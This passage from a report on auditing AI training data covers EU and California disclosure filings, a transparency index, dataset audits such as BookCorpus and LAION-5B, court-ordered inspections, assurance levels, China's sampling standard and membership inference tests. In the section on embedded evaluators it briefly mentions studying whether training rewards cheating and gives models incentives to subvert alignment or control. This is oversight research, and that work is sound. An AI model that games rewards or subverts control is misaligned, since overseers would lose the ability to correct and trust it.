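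A score of this kind measures whether a provider has completed the form, not whether it has listed all its data. It can reveal blank fields, missing sections and replies that do not address the question, and a regulator could use it to decide which summaries to query first. All four labelled summaries scored 100 per cent for transparency about user data, apparently because the providers reported that they had used none. Larkfield, the invented developer, could get the same mark by ticking "no", even though it had used 200 million chatbot conversations. If it admitted to using them, it would have to answer the follow-up questions and might lose marks on the description.

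Blankvoort and colleagues define "correctness", one of the six qualities, as information that is accurate, validated and reliable. But the evaluators worked from the published documents, so they could catch an answer that was in the wrong field or contradicted another page far more easily than one that was plausible but false. The second evaluator reviewed the first one's marks instead of scoring the summaries separately, so the lack of recorded disagreements is weak evidence that two independent evaluators would give the same marks.

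The five documents show that the template is workable, but they are a small sample, and most came from organisations that already favoured openness. Blankvoort and colleagues asked the four providers of labelled summaries to discuss the findings, and only the Apertus team had replied when they wrote. It accepted the criticisms and planned to correct the problems in its next summary.

### What changed when fines became possible

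The duty to publish a summary applied to new models from August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce it. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) looked at what OpenAI, Google and Mistral did in the first four months. All three had released models in the EU and signed a code of practice that commits them to publishing summaries. Each had instead described its training data in a short passage of its ordinary documentation, a single sentence in the case of OpenAI's GPT-5.

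Open Future suggested that the companies were delaying, each waiting for another to publish the first full summary. The dates on OpenAI's later documents fit that explanation. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July 2026 and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, just before enforcement began on 2 August. Both are marked as first versions. The company may have needed the year to prepare, but the deadline and the threat of fines seem to have prompted it to publish when the legal duty alone had not.

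OpenAI followed with a summary for GPT-6 Astra dated 2 September, and Anthropic has published one for Claude Opus 5. These summaries improve on a single sentence in a model's documentation. They are dated, and their fixed form lets a reader compare two companies' answers to the same question.

A developer can follow the template and still leave an auditor uncertain about which data its summary covers. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that its disclosures about types and quantities of data "apply to GPT-6 Astra and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". If OpenAI later trained the model on a new dataset, a reader could not tell from the first version of the summary whether its figures included that dataset. The template's broad size ranges make this worse, because a developer could add a lot of text and stay within the range it had ticked.

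Open Future's second explanation for the delay was that all large developers train on more or less the same public material, namely everything they can reach, and that honest summaries would make this obvious. If so, their lists of the most heavily crawled domains should be nearly identical, and publishing them would reveal very little. Auditors could use the lists in either case. If a large website appeared on three developers' lists but not on a fourth's, they could ask the fourth developer why. The omission would not prove that the developer had lied, since it might have respected the site's request not to be crawled.

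### The California filings, topic by topic

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have posted documents in response to AB 2013. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a short page in its help centre. Shen and colleagues, who compared the filings, report that Google's is similarly brief and covers all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. The table lists some of the answers and what they leave unanswered.

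| Topic | Published answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | OpenAI: public data, data from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers | The name of any source |
| Purpose | OpenAI: to help its systems better understand human language and the world | Which data serve which purpose |
| Number of data points | OpenAI: "trillions of tokens" | Any figure from two trillion upwards |
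| Copyrighted, trademarked or patented data | Google: datasets "may include or reference" such material | Whether they do, and how much |
| Purchased or licensed datasets | Google: it uses protected material under licences "or pursuant to law" | Which datasets have no licence |
| Personal information | OpenAI: it takes steps to reduce the amount | How much remains |
| Aggregate consumer information | Google: some datasets include this "and/or personal information" | Which of the two they include |
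| Synthetic data | OpenAI: yes | Which models produced it |

AB 2013 treats personal information and aggregate consumer information as separate topics, but Google joins them with "and/or", so its sentence doesn't give a definite answer on either. Its phrase about licences is similarly unclear, because it covers both works that Google has paid for and works that it believes it may use without paying.

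Anthropic's filing is the most detailed. Shen and colleagues report that the company tries to address every topic and gives some information about how it acquires and processes data. xAI's disclosure is short, and the judge in xAI's lawsuit treated it as only partial compliance.

OpenAI's description of its sources predates the Californian duty. In August 2025 the company wrote that it had trained GPT-5 on public information from the internet, information it accesses with partners, and information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". The help-centre page uses almost the same words for OpenAI's generative AI systems in general and adds that they also use synthetic data. Readers therefore cannot use these descriptions to find out how the training data changed from one model to the next.

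OpenAI's list also does not distinguish one company from another. Larkfield's five sources all fit it, so Larkfield could accurately post the list under its own name. A filing this general is easy to make accurate, and an auditor who confirmed it would learn almost nothing about Larkfield.

Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three filings is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to change how developers train their models. Orr adds that copyright holders cannot learn from OpenAI's filing whether the company used their work, and borrows the legal scholar Evelyn Douek's phrase "transparency theater" for such disclosures. The companies can fairly reply that they supplied the high-level summary the law asks for. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) similarly describes the early filings as keeping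 close to the law's wording without detailing particular datasets.

The law firm Goodwin (2026) reports that many smaller developers appeared to be waiting for OpenAI and Anthropic to publish first, and will probably model their own filings on those two companies' filings. If California does not object to the early examples, vague answers could become normal practice before any court rules on whether they are sufficient.

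### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The index is a much harder test than AB 2013. Its 100 indicators cover a model's inputs, the model itself and its use, and 20 of them concern data. These include the five largest sources of each type of data, the instructions given to people who write training material, how much those people earn and where they live, and whether anyone outside the company has direct access to the data.

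Two researchers independently scored each of the 13 companies on each indicator and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. They settled the remaining 138 cases by discussion. The average score was about 40 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney tied for last place with 14.

Companies changed less than that fall from 58 to 40 suggests. Wan and colleagues rewrote most of the test, so 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. They also made some of the surviving indicators stricter. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for describing its language model's abilities as broadly as "text generation".

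The list of companies changed too. Four of the 13 were new to the index, and they scored 14, 14, 26 and 32. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the apparent fall. But some companies did withdraw information. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. Mistral had also stopped submitting its own report.

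The scores on data are lower than the overall averages. The table covers 17 of the 20 data indicators. Twelve are about how companies acquire their data, and five are about its properties: size, languages, subject areas, outside access and whether someone else could recreate the dataset.

| Company | Acquisition | Properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
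| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 31% | 15% |

OpenAI's score of 8 per cent means that it met one of the 12 indicators. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although journalists have reported many licensing deals. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to measure its model's abilities. Releasing a model's weights did not guarantee openness about its training data, as the scores of Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek show.

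Wan and colleagues see the wide range of scores as evidence that companies choose how much to disclose. They accept that copyright lawsuits, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, discourage disclosure. But they argue that if outside pressures fully explained the scores, IBM could not have scored 100 per cent on data while others scored zero.

IBM has shown that a commercial developer can answer all 20 questions about data, but it is still disputed whether OpenAI or Anthropic could do so without too much harm to their business. IBM estimates that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million to build, including $4 million for data processing. A company that sells small models to businesses, as IBM does, may gain customers by being open about its data, and it has fewer trade secrets at stake than a frontier developer.

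The scores describe models that were current in May 2025. Wan and colleagues had finalized the scores by October 2025, before AB 2013 took effect and before the large developers published their EU summaries. Anthropic and OpenAI might now score better on some questions about crawling and data size. Their Californian filings would probably improve their scores little, because a phrase such as "publicly available data" does not name five sources.

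The index also has limits as a model for an audit. Developers have to list only the five largest sources of each type, which keeps the work manageable, but a developer could earn the point without mentioning that its sixth-largest public dataset was a collection of pirated books. The researchers checked whether a company had disclosed something but did not check the disclosure against the data, so IBM could still have scored 95 if it had misreported a source. The indicator on outside access comes closest to an auditor's concerns, because it identifies companies whose data someone else can examine.

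### What food labels suggest

Supporters of training-data disclosure often compare it to nutrition labels. Shen and colleagues treat the comparison as a warning, because nearly half of the labels the US Food and Drug Administration tested in 1994 were wrong about vitamins, though the test results were more encouraging overall.

*Food Labeling* (2008), a report by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes two rounds of tests, each on 300 randomly selected products. A label failed on calories, fat or sugar if the food contained more than 120 per cent of the declared amount, and on a naturally occurring vitamin if it contained less than 80 per cent.

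| Share outside the permitted range | 1994 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| All nutrients tested | 13% | 9% |
| Vitamin A | 48% | 47% |
| Vitamin C | 48% | 12% |
| Iron | 32% | 31% |

Most label figures were therefore acceptable. Deseret News (1994) reported accuracy of 93 per cent for calories and 94 per cent for fat, the figure most shoppers looked for. Some of the errors may not have been the manufacturers' fault. FDA (1996) said in its announcement of the second round that most discrepancies were small and that vitamin A was hard to measure in a standard way. Vitamin C errors may have fallen because manufacturers corrected their labels after the first round, though two samples are not enough to be sure.

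These results give a fairly good account of labels during a period when the agency was randomly testing food bought off the shelves, but they do not show how companies behave when nobody checks. As of 2008, the agency had done no random testing since the 1990s, and it told GAO that it had no plans to resume. Between 2000 and 2006 it tested 1,651 products and found violations in 24 per cent. Inspectors often chose products that already looked suspicious, such as a candy bar whose label listed no fat or sugar, so nobody could work out from this sample how accurate the average label was.

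If a frontier developer reported that a huge web crawl contained no personal information, the claim would be so hard to believe that a regulator could challenge it without seeing any data. A believable false answer would go unchallenged. GAO's *Nutrition Labeling* (1994) similarly warned, when nutrition labels were new, that inspectors who only read a label could not verify the amounts printed on it.

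The analogy with food labels fails in other respects, mostly to the auditor's disadvantage. Even a competitor can have a carton of juice tested, but buying access to a chatbot doesn't give the buyer its training data. A food label also gives a number in a defined unit with a legal tolerance, so a test can prove it wrong. The answers under AB 2013 are often too broad to be proved wrong, so OpenAI and Google might well score close to 100 per cent if a regulator measured their accuracy as the Food and Drug Administration did for food labels.

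Juice makers and AI developers also have different motives. A juice maker that overstates its vitamin C risks a warning letter and the cost of relabeling, and an honest label would not expose it to anything like the copyright suits that discourage developers from being frank about their training data.

Only a few companies train frontier models, so a regulator with the right to see their data could examine all of them each year instead of a random sample. By contrast, the Food and Drug Administration was responsible for more than 65,000 domestic food companies in 2007 and inspected fewer than 15,000 of them.

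## What outsiders found when they could examine the data

No regulator routinely inspects frontier training data, but outsiders have sometimes been able to compare a dataset's description with its files. Most of these comparisons involved datasets that anyone could download. In a few cases, a judge made a company open its records, and outsiders found facts that the company's public descriptions had left out.

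### BookCorpus

BookCorpus is a collection of self-published books that researchers in Toronto and at MIT copied from the ebook website Smashwords. Google used it to train BERT, an influential early language model, and OpenAI used it for its early GPT models. The dataset's creators described it in one short paragraph and six statistics. Years later, in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, Bandy and Vincent (2021) worked through every datasheet question on the creators' behalf.

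Bandy and Vincent had trouble getting the files. The creators had withdrawn the dataset and told visitors to collect their own copy from Smashwords, but a security flaw on the creators' website still allowed downloads. Bandy and Vincent used the flaw and reported it. Without the flaw, they would have had only the original paragraph and other people's imitations of the dataset.

| Topic | What the creators had published | What the files showed |
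|---|---|---|
| Number of books | 11,038 | 7,185 different books; the rest were duplicates |
| Length | Every book has more than 20,000 words | 655 files were shorter and 98 were empty |
| Genres | Totals for three genres, including romance | 26 per cent romance, compared with 16 per cent on Smashwords |
| Copyright | The books were free | Many contained notices forbidding redistribution |
| Authors' consent | Nothing | No sign that anyone had asked |
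| Dates of collection | Nothing | Unknown |
| Pay of the people who collected the books | Nothing | Unknown |

The creators reported 984,846,357 words, and Bandy and Vincent counted the same number in the files that listed the books sentence by sentence. To count the books, Bandy and Vincent looked for repeated file names, compared the matching files with a standard program and read the five exceptions themselves. Six books appeared five times each.

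If the creators had filled in a datasheet, they would have had to answer questions about redundancy, missing information and copyright. If they had checked carefully, they would probably have found the duplicates, since most had identical names. But if they had trusted their own total, they would have written "11,038" in the datasheet, and a reader without the files could not have corrected it.

Even with the files, Bandy and Vincent could not answer several questions, including whether the creators had kept the raw data. They also could not confirm that they had the version Google and OpenAI used. Some of the empty files, for example, may once have held books that the creators later removed. An auditor of a frontier model would face the same doubt unless the developer had kept an unchanged copy of the data for each training run.

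Bandy and Vincent's datasheet contains small errors. They estimate that about 3,490 authors contributed to BookCorpus, but they used 7,815 books in the calculation instead of 7,185, which would have given about 3,210. They also give both 406 and 438 as the number of books that were no longer free, with the same total price. These errors don't undermine the main findings, and readers can spot the first one because Bandy and Vincent published their working. If Larkfield, the invented developer, made the same mistake in a public summary, nobody outside the company could trace it.

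### LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a public list of more than five billion links to images on the web, each with a description. Stability AI funded it and used it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) showed that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

According to Fortune (2023), the investigation began with a tip from another researcher, who had noticed suspicious keywords in the descriptions of images in a public dataset. The metadata therefore gave the first warning, though they could not confirm it. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains how Thiel's team tested the suspicion without looking at the images:

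1. The team used tools such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which reduces an image to a short fingerprint that stays similar if someone resizes or slightly alters the picture.
2. It compared the fingerprints with databases of known abuse images, which child protection organisations maintain.
3. It reported the matches to the responsible organisations in the United States and Canada, and the Canadian organisation confirmed those it could.

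The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the search covered more than 32 million entries, well under 1 per cent of the dataset. The search found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably much higher, because fingerprints of known images cannot detect new ones and some links had stopped working.

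LAION had published a datasheet with the dataset in 2022. One of the standard questions is whether any content might offend or distress people, and the creators of almost any large web crawl could truthfully answer yes. A yes would not have revealed that the links led to thousands of illegal images. LAION's leaders had suspected the problem but had not measured it. 404 Media found public chat messages in which they discussed the possibility of such material.

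This case also shows that an auditor may need more than the data. Thiel's team depended on databases that few organisations are allowed to hold, and the law would have prevented it from viewing a sample of the images. Random sampling would also have been of little use, because if 3,226 links in five billion were illegal, a sample of 30,000 would probably contain none.

LAION took the dataset offline. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024) describes its return the following year, after LAION removed 2,236 links. Nobody could take back the copies that people had already downloaded. A company with a closed dataset could delete such images from its own servers much more easily, but outsiders would have had no way to find them. We can't infer much about other public datasets from the LAION result, because Thiel's team did not scan them.

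### Licences and identity documents

In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and lawyers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their creators. It compared the licence each creator had chosen with the one shown on popular hosting websites. The websites omitted the licence in more than 70 per cent of cases and had error rates above 50 per cent.

A datasheet would have helped more here than with LAION-5B, because a dataset's creator knows which licence they chose. Many of the errors arose later, when other people copied or combined datasets without including the licence. The auditors could find such errors by reading papers, repositories and licence texts, and had little need to search the data. But a dataset's terms may not match its contents. BookCorpus had no stated copyright restrictions, but a sentence forbidding redistribution appeared in it 111 times.

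A 2025 audit looked at personal information in CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images. The researchers examined about 0.1 per cent of it and found thousands of images of documents such as passports, credit cards and birth certificates. They also confirmed more than 800 job applications, many of which named people the researchers could find online. CommonPool's creators had used software to blur faces, but the researchers found hundreds it had missed.

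A datasheet could have described the blurring accurately and still given readers the wrong impression. Similarly, an auditor checking Larkfield's claim that it removed medical records from its crawl might confirm that the filter ran but never measure how many records it missed.

### Inspection under a court order

Authors and newspapers that sued OpenAI for copyright infringement have examined some of its training data. Under 2024 rules in the authors' case, their lawyers could read the data at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet connection. Visitors had to show identification, sign a log and a confidentiality agreement, and leave phones, cameras and laptops outside. OpenAI could lend them a separate computer for notes. They could take the notes away at the end of the day, under supervision, but could not copy any training data.

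*The New York Times* and the *Daily News* searched OpenAI's data through two virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. Their lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours looking for the newspapers' articles by 14 November 2024, when OpenAI's engineers erased the results stored on one machine. The company recovered much of the material but not the original file names and folder structure. The newspapers told the court that without these they could not use the results to determine where OpenAI had used their articles to build its models. They did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the results on purpose. OpenAI replied that a settings change the newspapers requested had caused the problem, and that it had lost no files.

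Either way, the inspectors had stored their findings on a machine that the other side controlled. Brundage and colleagues recommend running audits in secure environments where the company can neither observe nor influence the tests. That protects the findings from interference, but an auditor would also want a backup that the company could not delete.

The newspapers and OpenAI also disagreed about who should search the datasets. The newspapers argued that OpenAI was better placed to do it, and it probably was, since it had built the datasets and knew how they were stored. But the newspapers would then have had to trust OpenAI's account of the results. A reasonable compromise would be for the auditor to write the search, plant a few known passages in the data to test it, and watch it run.

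The inspections show that outsiders can read a secret corpus under strict controls, but they are a poor substitute for an audit. Lawyers look for their own clients' works, so a newspaper's lawyers have no reason to search for medical records or instructions for making weapons. Confidentiality orders also keep most of the findings from the public.

### Pirated books and nine magazines

Much more came to light in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit in which three authors accused the company of copying their books. According to the evidence described in Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling, Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books from three collections and stored them in a central library, from which it chose works for training. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages.

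Alsup ruled that US copyright law permits training on the books as fair use but does not permit building a permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic later settled the case for $1.5 billion.

The company's public account had been far less specific. Its 2024 model card for Claude 3 described a mixture of publicly available information from the internet, non-public data from third parties, data from labelling services and contractors, and data that Anthropic had generated itself. No reader could have worked out from the phrase "publicly available" that Anthropic had downloaded millions of pirated books, though a lawyer might argue that the phrase covered them because anyone can download from a pirate library.

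The datasheet question about how the creators acquired their data would have covered the downloads, but a candid answer would have amounted to a confession. The authors learned about the downloads because a court could compel the company to produce documents and make its employees testify. The ruling describes what Anthropic acquired and kept, but doesn't list which books went into which Claude model.

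Companies compelled to disclose their training data do not always give believable answers. In a copyright case in September 2026, Meta had identified nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as the ones it used to train its AI. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge told Meta's lawyer that the chance of there being only nine "seems rather fanciful to me".

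The judge's doubt rested on plausibility. Nine issues in 17 years is about one every two years, which is an odd way to collect magazines but a likely result of an incomplete search. Still, to prove that Meta used a tenth issue, the plaintiffs would need Meta's files or some other independent record.

Meta's earlier public statements were even less specific. When it released Llama 3 in 2024, it described the training data as more than 15 trillion tokens from publicly available sources. That description made no claim about magazines that anyone could dispute. The list of nine was open to challenge because it was specific, which is a good reason for regulators to ask for names and numbers even when they cannot check each one.

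### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have recently given outsiders access by agreement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work with employee-like access. They have company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require METR to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

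It is unclear whether METR is allowed to open the stored training data. Anthropic lists training information as too commercially sensitive to publish and presents access for evaluators as the alternative, which suggests that METR can see at least some of it. None of the reviews METR published in October and November 2026 covered training data. They dealt with the risk of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's models, the automation of AI research, and OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents.

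OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in November 2026. Their work covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive.

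Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* agrees that the access is not comparable to an employee's, and sets out the terms in useful detail:

- Its staff have six weeks at OpenAI, starting in early December, and OpenAI approves each of them beforehand.
- They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning.
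- They can read selected alignment tests, safety documents, and transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs.
- They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI pays Transluce nothing. It can request the removal of non-public information, though its board's safety committee will receive the full report.

The list does not include training datasets, but it does include transcripts of reinforcement learning runs, which are samples of what the model learned from. Transluce could use the transcripts to check, for instance, whether a scoring program rewarded cheating, but not whether OpenAI had trained on a particular book.

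Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with six people at OpenAI for four months. One of its four topics is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert attempts to align or control them. To answer that question, Apollo Research would probably have to study some training tasks and how OpenAI scores them. Apollo Research has not announced an audit of where the data came from or whether OpenAI had permission to use it.

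The current agreements cover training data only marginally, if at all. This may be a sensible priority. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by researchers at a British policy institute and others, recommends that evaluators begin with the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the agents' permissions, and model alignment, areas where the developer's own use of its models could do damage quickly. But as a result, newspaper lawyers have had a firmer right to search a frontier developer's training text than any of the safety evaluators has announced.

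A developer could change this with a contract that includes training data in the information embedded evaluators receive. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what that information should include. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years, so money need not be the obstacle.

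### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues offer the most developed proposal for that list. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each of which includes the access granted at the levels below it.

| Level | What the auditor receives about training data | An example at Larkfield | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Formal statements about the training process | A signed statement that the crawl contains no medical records | Any deliberate concealment |
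| AAL-2, moderate | Parts of the data, samples of training logs and records of computing power | Ten million pages of the crawl and one week of logs | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs |
| AAL-3, high | The training data, with detailed logs and cryptographic "proof of training" | All five sources, with evidence that the final model learned from them | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring system |
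| AAL-4, very high | The right to inspect the data, with logs throughout the company's systems that reveal tampering | Unannounced visits by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

An AAL-1 auditor would take a datasheet signed by Larkfield's head of data engineering largely at face value and look for glaring conflicts with other documents. An auditor at that level could have read Anthropic's description of Claude 3's data, interviewed a few senior staff and reported that nothing seemed wrong.

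At AAL-2 the auditor can test particular answers, but how much the tests show depends on who picks the sample. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors at this level assume that the areas they sample are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. If Larkfield chose the ten million pages, it could choose clean ones. An auditor who chose the pages from a full index would learn more from the same amount of reading, though Larkfield would also have to show that the index was complete.

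AAL-3 is the lowest level at which an auditor has a serious chance of judging completeness. The auditor can examine anything in the company and can compare its total use of computing power with the training runs it has declared. That comparison could expose a large secret run, but it would not by itself expose a secret dataset, because Larkfield could swap some web pages for pirated books within a declared run without changing the amount of computing power used. The auditor would need the logs and the proof of training to catch the swap, and the methods for producing that proof are still immature.

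Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 might be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. Even the highest cost estimates are small compared with the $1.5 billion that Anthropic paid over its pirated books.

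Real arrangements can mix features of different levels. Transluce has six weeks at OpenAI, the length of an AAL-1 audit, but it can also read safety documents that Brundage and colleagues reserve for AAL-2. The newspapers' lawyers could search training data much as in an AAL-3 audit, but only for one narrow purpose and without the other access that level includes. Because a single level for the whole audit could mislead readers about the data, it would be safer for auditors to state separately how far they checked the data, the models and the company's management.

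Brundage and colleagues also don't set a pass mark. An AAL-3 auditor could read all of Larkfield's crawl, find 5,000 medical records and still not know whether to pass or fail the company. The levels describe how sure the auditor is, so somebody else has to decide how many medical records are acceptable.

### China's pass marks

China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It gives sample sizes and pass marks for training data, which neither the EU template nor California's AB 2013 does. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the standard into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

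The standard focuses mainly on "illegal and unhealthy" information, which it divides into 29 types. Before collecting from a source, a company must test a random sample, and must not collect from the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or unhealthy. The company must repeat the test after collection. An appendix describes how an assessor can check the results.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
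|---|---|---|
| Content, read by people | 4,000 items each for text, images, audio and video | 96 per cent acceptable |
| Content, tested by software | 10 per cent of the data of each type | 98 per cent acceptable |
| The company's tests of its sources | 10 per cent of the records | No source above 5 per cent collected or used |
| Data the company collected itself | 1,000 items | Every item has a record of its time and source |
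| Data that others had forbidden the company to collect | 100 items | None |
| Open datasets | 10 per cent of the datasets | All comply with their licence or have authorisation |
| Purchased data | 10 per cent of the transactions | All have a valid contract, supporting documents from the supplier and a record of the company's review |
| Users' data | 10 per cent, or 1,000 items | All have a record of the user's authorisation |

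Several of these rows resemble datasheet questions with a test added. Gebru and colleagues ask whether people consented, while the Chinese assessor picks 1,000 items of user data and looks for an authorisation record for each. The assessor also interviews the person in charge of intellectual property to see whether they understand the job. Larkfield's answers would be much harder to fudge than under AB 2013, because the assessor could see when a record was missing.

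The pass marks are uneven. A company fails if a single item lacks a collection record, but it can pass the manual content test with 160 bad items in 4,000. The software test allows up to 2 per cent of pages to be bad, which in Larkfield's crawl would be 160 million pages. The illegal links that Thiel's team found in LAION-5B made up less than one in a million of the total, so the dataset could have passed both content tests without removing any of them. These marks are meant to catch a generally dirty corpus, and a pass would not rule out a small number of extremely dangerous documents.

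The software test has another weakness. The standard suggests keywords and classification models both for filtering the data and for checking it afterwards. If Larkfield used the same keyword list for both, its data would almost certainly pass, whatever the list had missed. An assessor would need a list that Larkfield had not seen.

The workload could also be heavy, because a source can be as small as a single domain name. Larkfield crawled 40 million domains, so it would need 40 million tests before collection and another 40 million afterwards. An assessor would then review the records of at least four million tests from each round. Software could do most of this, but people would have to decide the doubtful cases.

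It is hard to say how strictly companies follow the standard. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, and the compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions lists it that way. But it is meant to support the registration of AI services with the authorities, so companies have a practical reason to comply. The sampling methods are in an appendix labelled "for reference", and the standard does not require the assessor to be independent of the company. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts in such a competitive industry.

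The standard is also an instrument of censorship. Its list of harmful content includes discrimination, breaches of privacy and copyright infringement, but it begins with incitement to subvert state power and also includes harming the national image. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of a companion standard in draft, comments that the draft's definition of safety covers the suppression of criticism of Communist Party rule. Another government could borrow the sampling method without the political categories, but it would have to write its own definition of unacceptable content, and an assessor can apply a numerical pass mark precisely even when the definition is vague or unjust.

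Alibaba and DeepSeek helped to draft the standard, and both score poorly for what they tell the public about how they acquire data. These facts are consistent because a company can pass all of these tests without publishing anything. But the assessor samples only from the data and records that the company provides, so the assessor would miss any source that Larkfield had left out of its records.

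## Tests that infer training data from the finished model

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, states in its datasheet that it did not train its model on a certain newspaper's articles. The newspaper doubts this, but nobody outside the company has a right to see the data. An auditor could still query the finished model and look for traces of the articles in its behaviour.

### How membership inference works

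A model tends to predict text from its training data slightly better than other text. Membership inference relies on this difference, and a simple version has four steps:

1. The auditor runs a document through the model and records how probable the model made each token, given the tokens before it.
2. The auditor averages the logarithms of these probabilities to get a score. A higher score means that the model predicted the document better.
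3. The auditor scores similar documents that were certainly not in the training data, and sets a threshold that few of them exceed.
4. The auditor flags every disputed document that scores above the threshold.

The true positive rate is the share of training documents that the test flags. The false positive rate is the share of other documents that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a document raises both rates.

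Raw scores favour text that is easy to predict, such as a standard copyright notice. Stronger tests therefore compare the suspect model with a reference model that did not train on the document. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that if both models predict the document well, it is probably just easy to predict, but if only the suspect model does, that suggests memorisation.

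Researchers often summarise a test with a single number, the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen training document scores higher than a randomly chosen document from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A test with a good AUC can still be useless for accusing anyone of training on a particular document, because the AUC also counts performance at thresholds where the test flags many documents that were not in the training data.

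Suppose the newspaper submits 1,000 disputed articles and Larkfield trained on 100 of them. A test that catches 10 per cent of training documents at a 1 per cent false positive rate would flag 10 of the 100 articles that Larkfield used and 9 of the 900 that it did not. An auditor who accused Larkfield over all 19 would be wrong about almost half of them. If the auditor relaxed the threshold until the test caught 30 of the used articles at a 10 per cent false positive rate, the test would also flag 90 of the 900 unused ones.

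The proportion of articles used in training matters just as much. If Larkfield had trained on only 10 of the 1,000, the stricter test would produce one correct hit and about ten false ones. The auditor doesn't normally know this proportion, since the test is meant to find it.

### Flawed comparisons

Early papers reported AUCs of around 0.8 on language models. Many of them used WikiMIA, a collection that treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training data and compares them with articles from after 2023. The newer articles describe newer events, so a test can separate the groups without detecting any effect of training. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how another team demonstrated this with a program that used only which words an article contained and never queried a model. It identified 94.7 per cent of the older articles at a 5 per cent false positive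 rate, far better than the best test proposed for WikiMIA. The newspaper would repeat the mistake if it compared its disputed articles from 2020 with articles it published after Larkfield had finished training.

To get a fair comparison, Wang and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers shuffled the training data and published the order. They took a copy of each model saved partway through training and compared text used in training before that point with text used after it. Because of the shuffling, the two groups should not differ in any other way, and programs that looked only at the text could not tell them apart. On models with up to 2.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), six published tests produced AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, none significantly better than guessing.

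### Stronger tests, with better reference models

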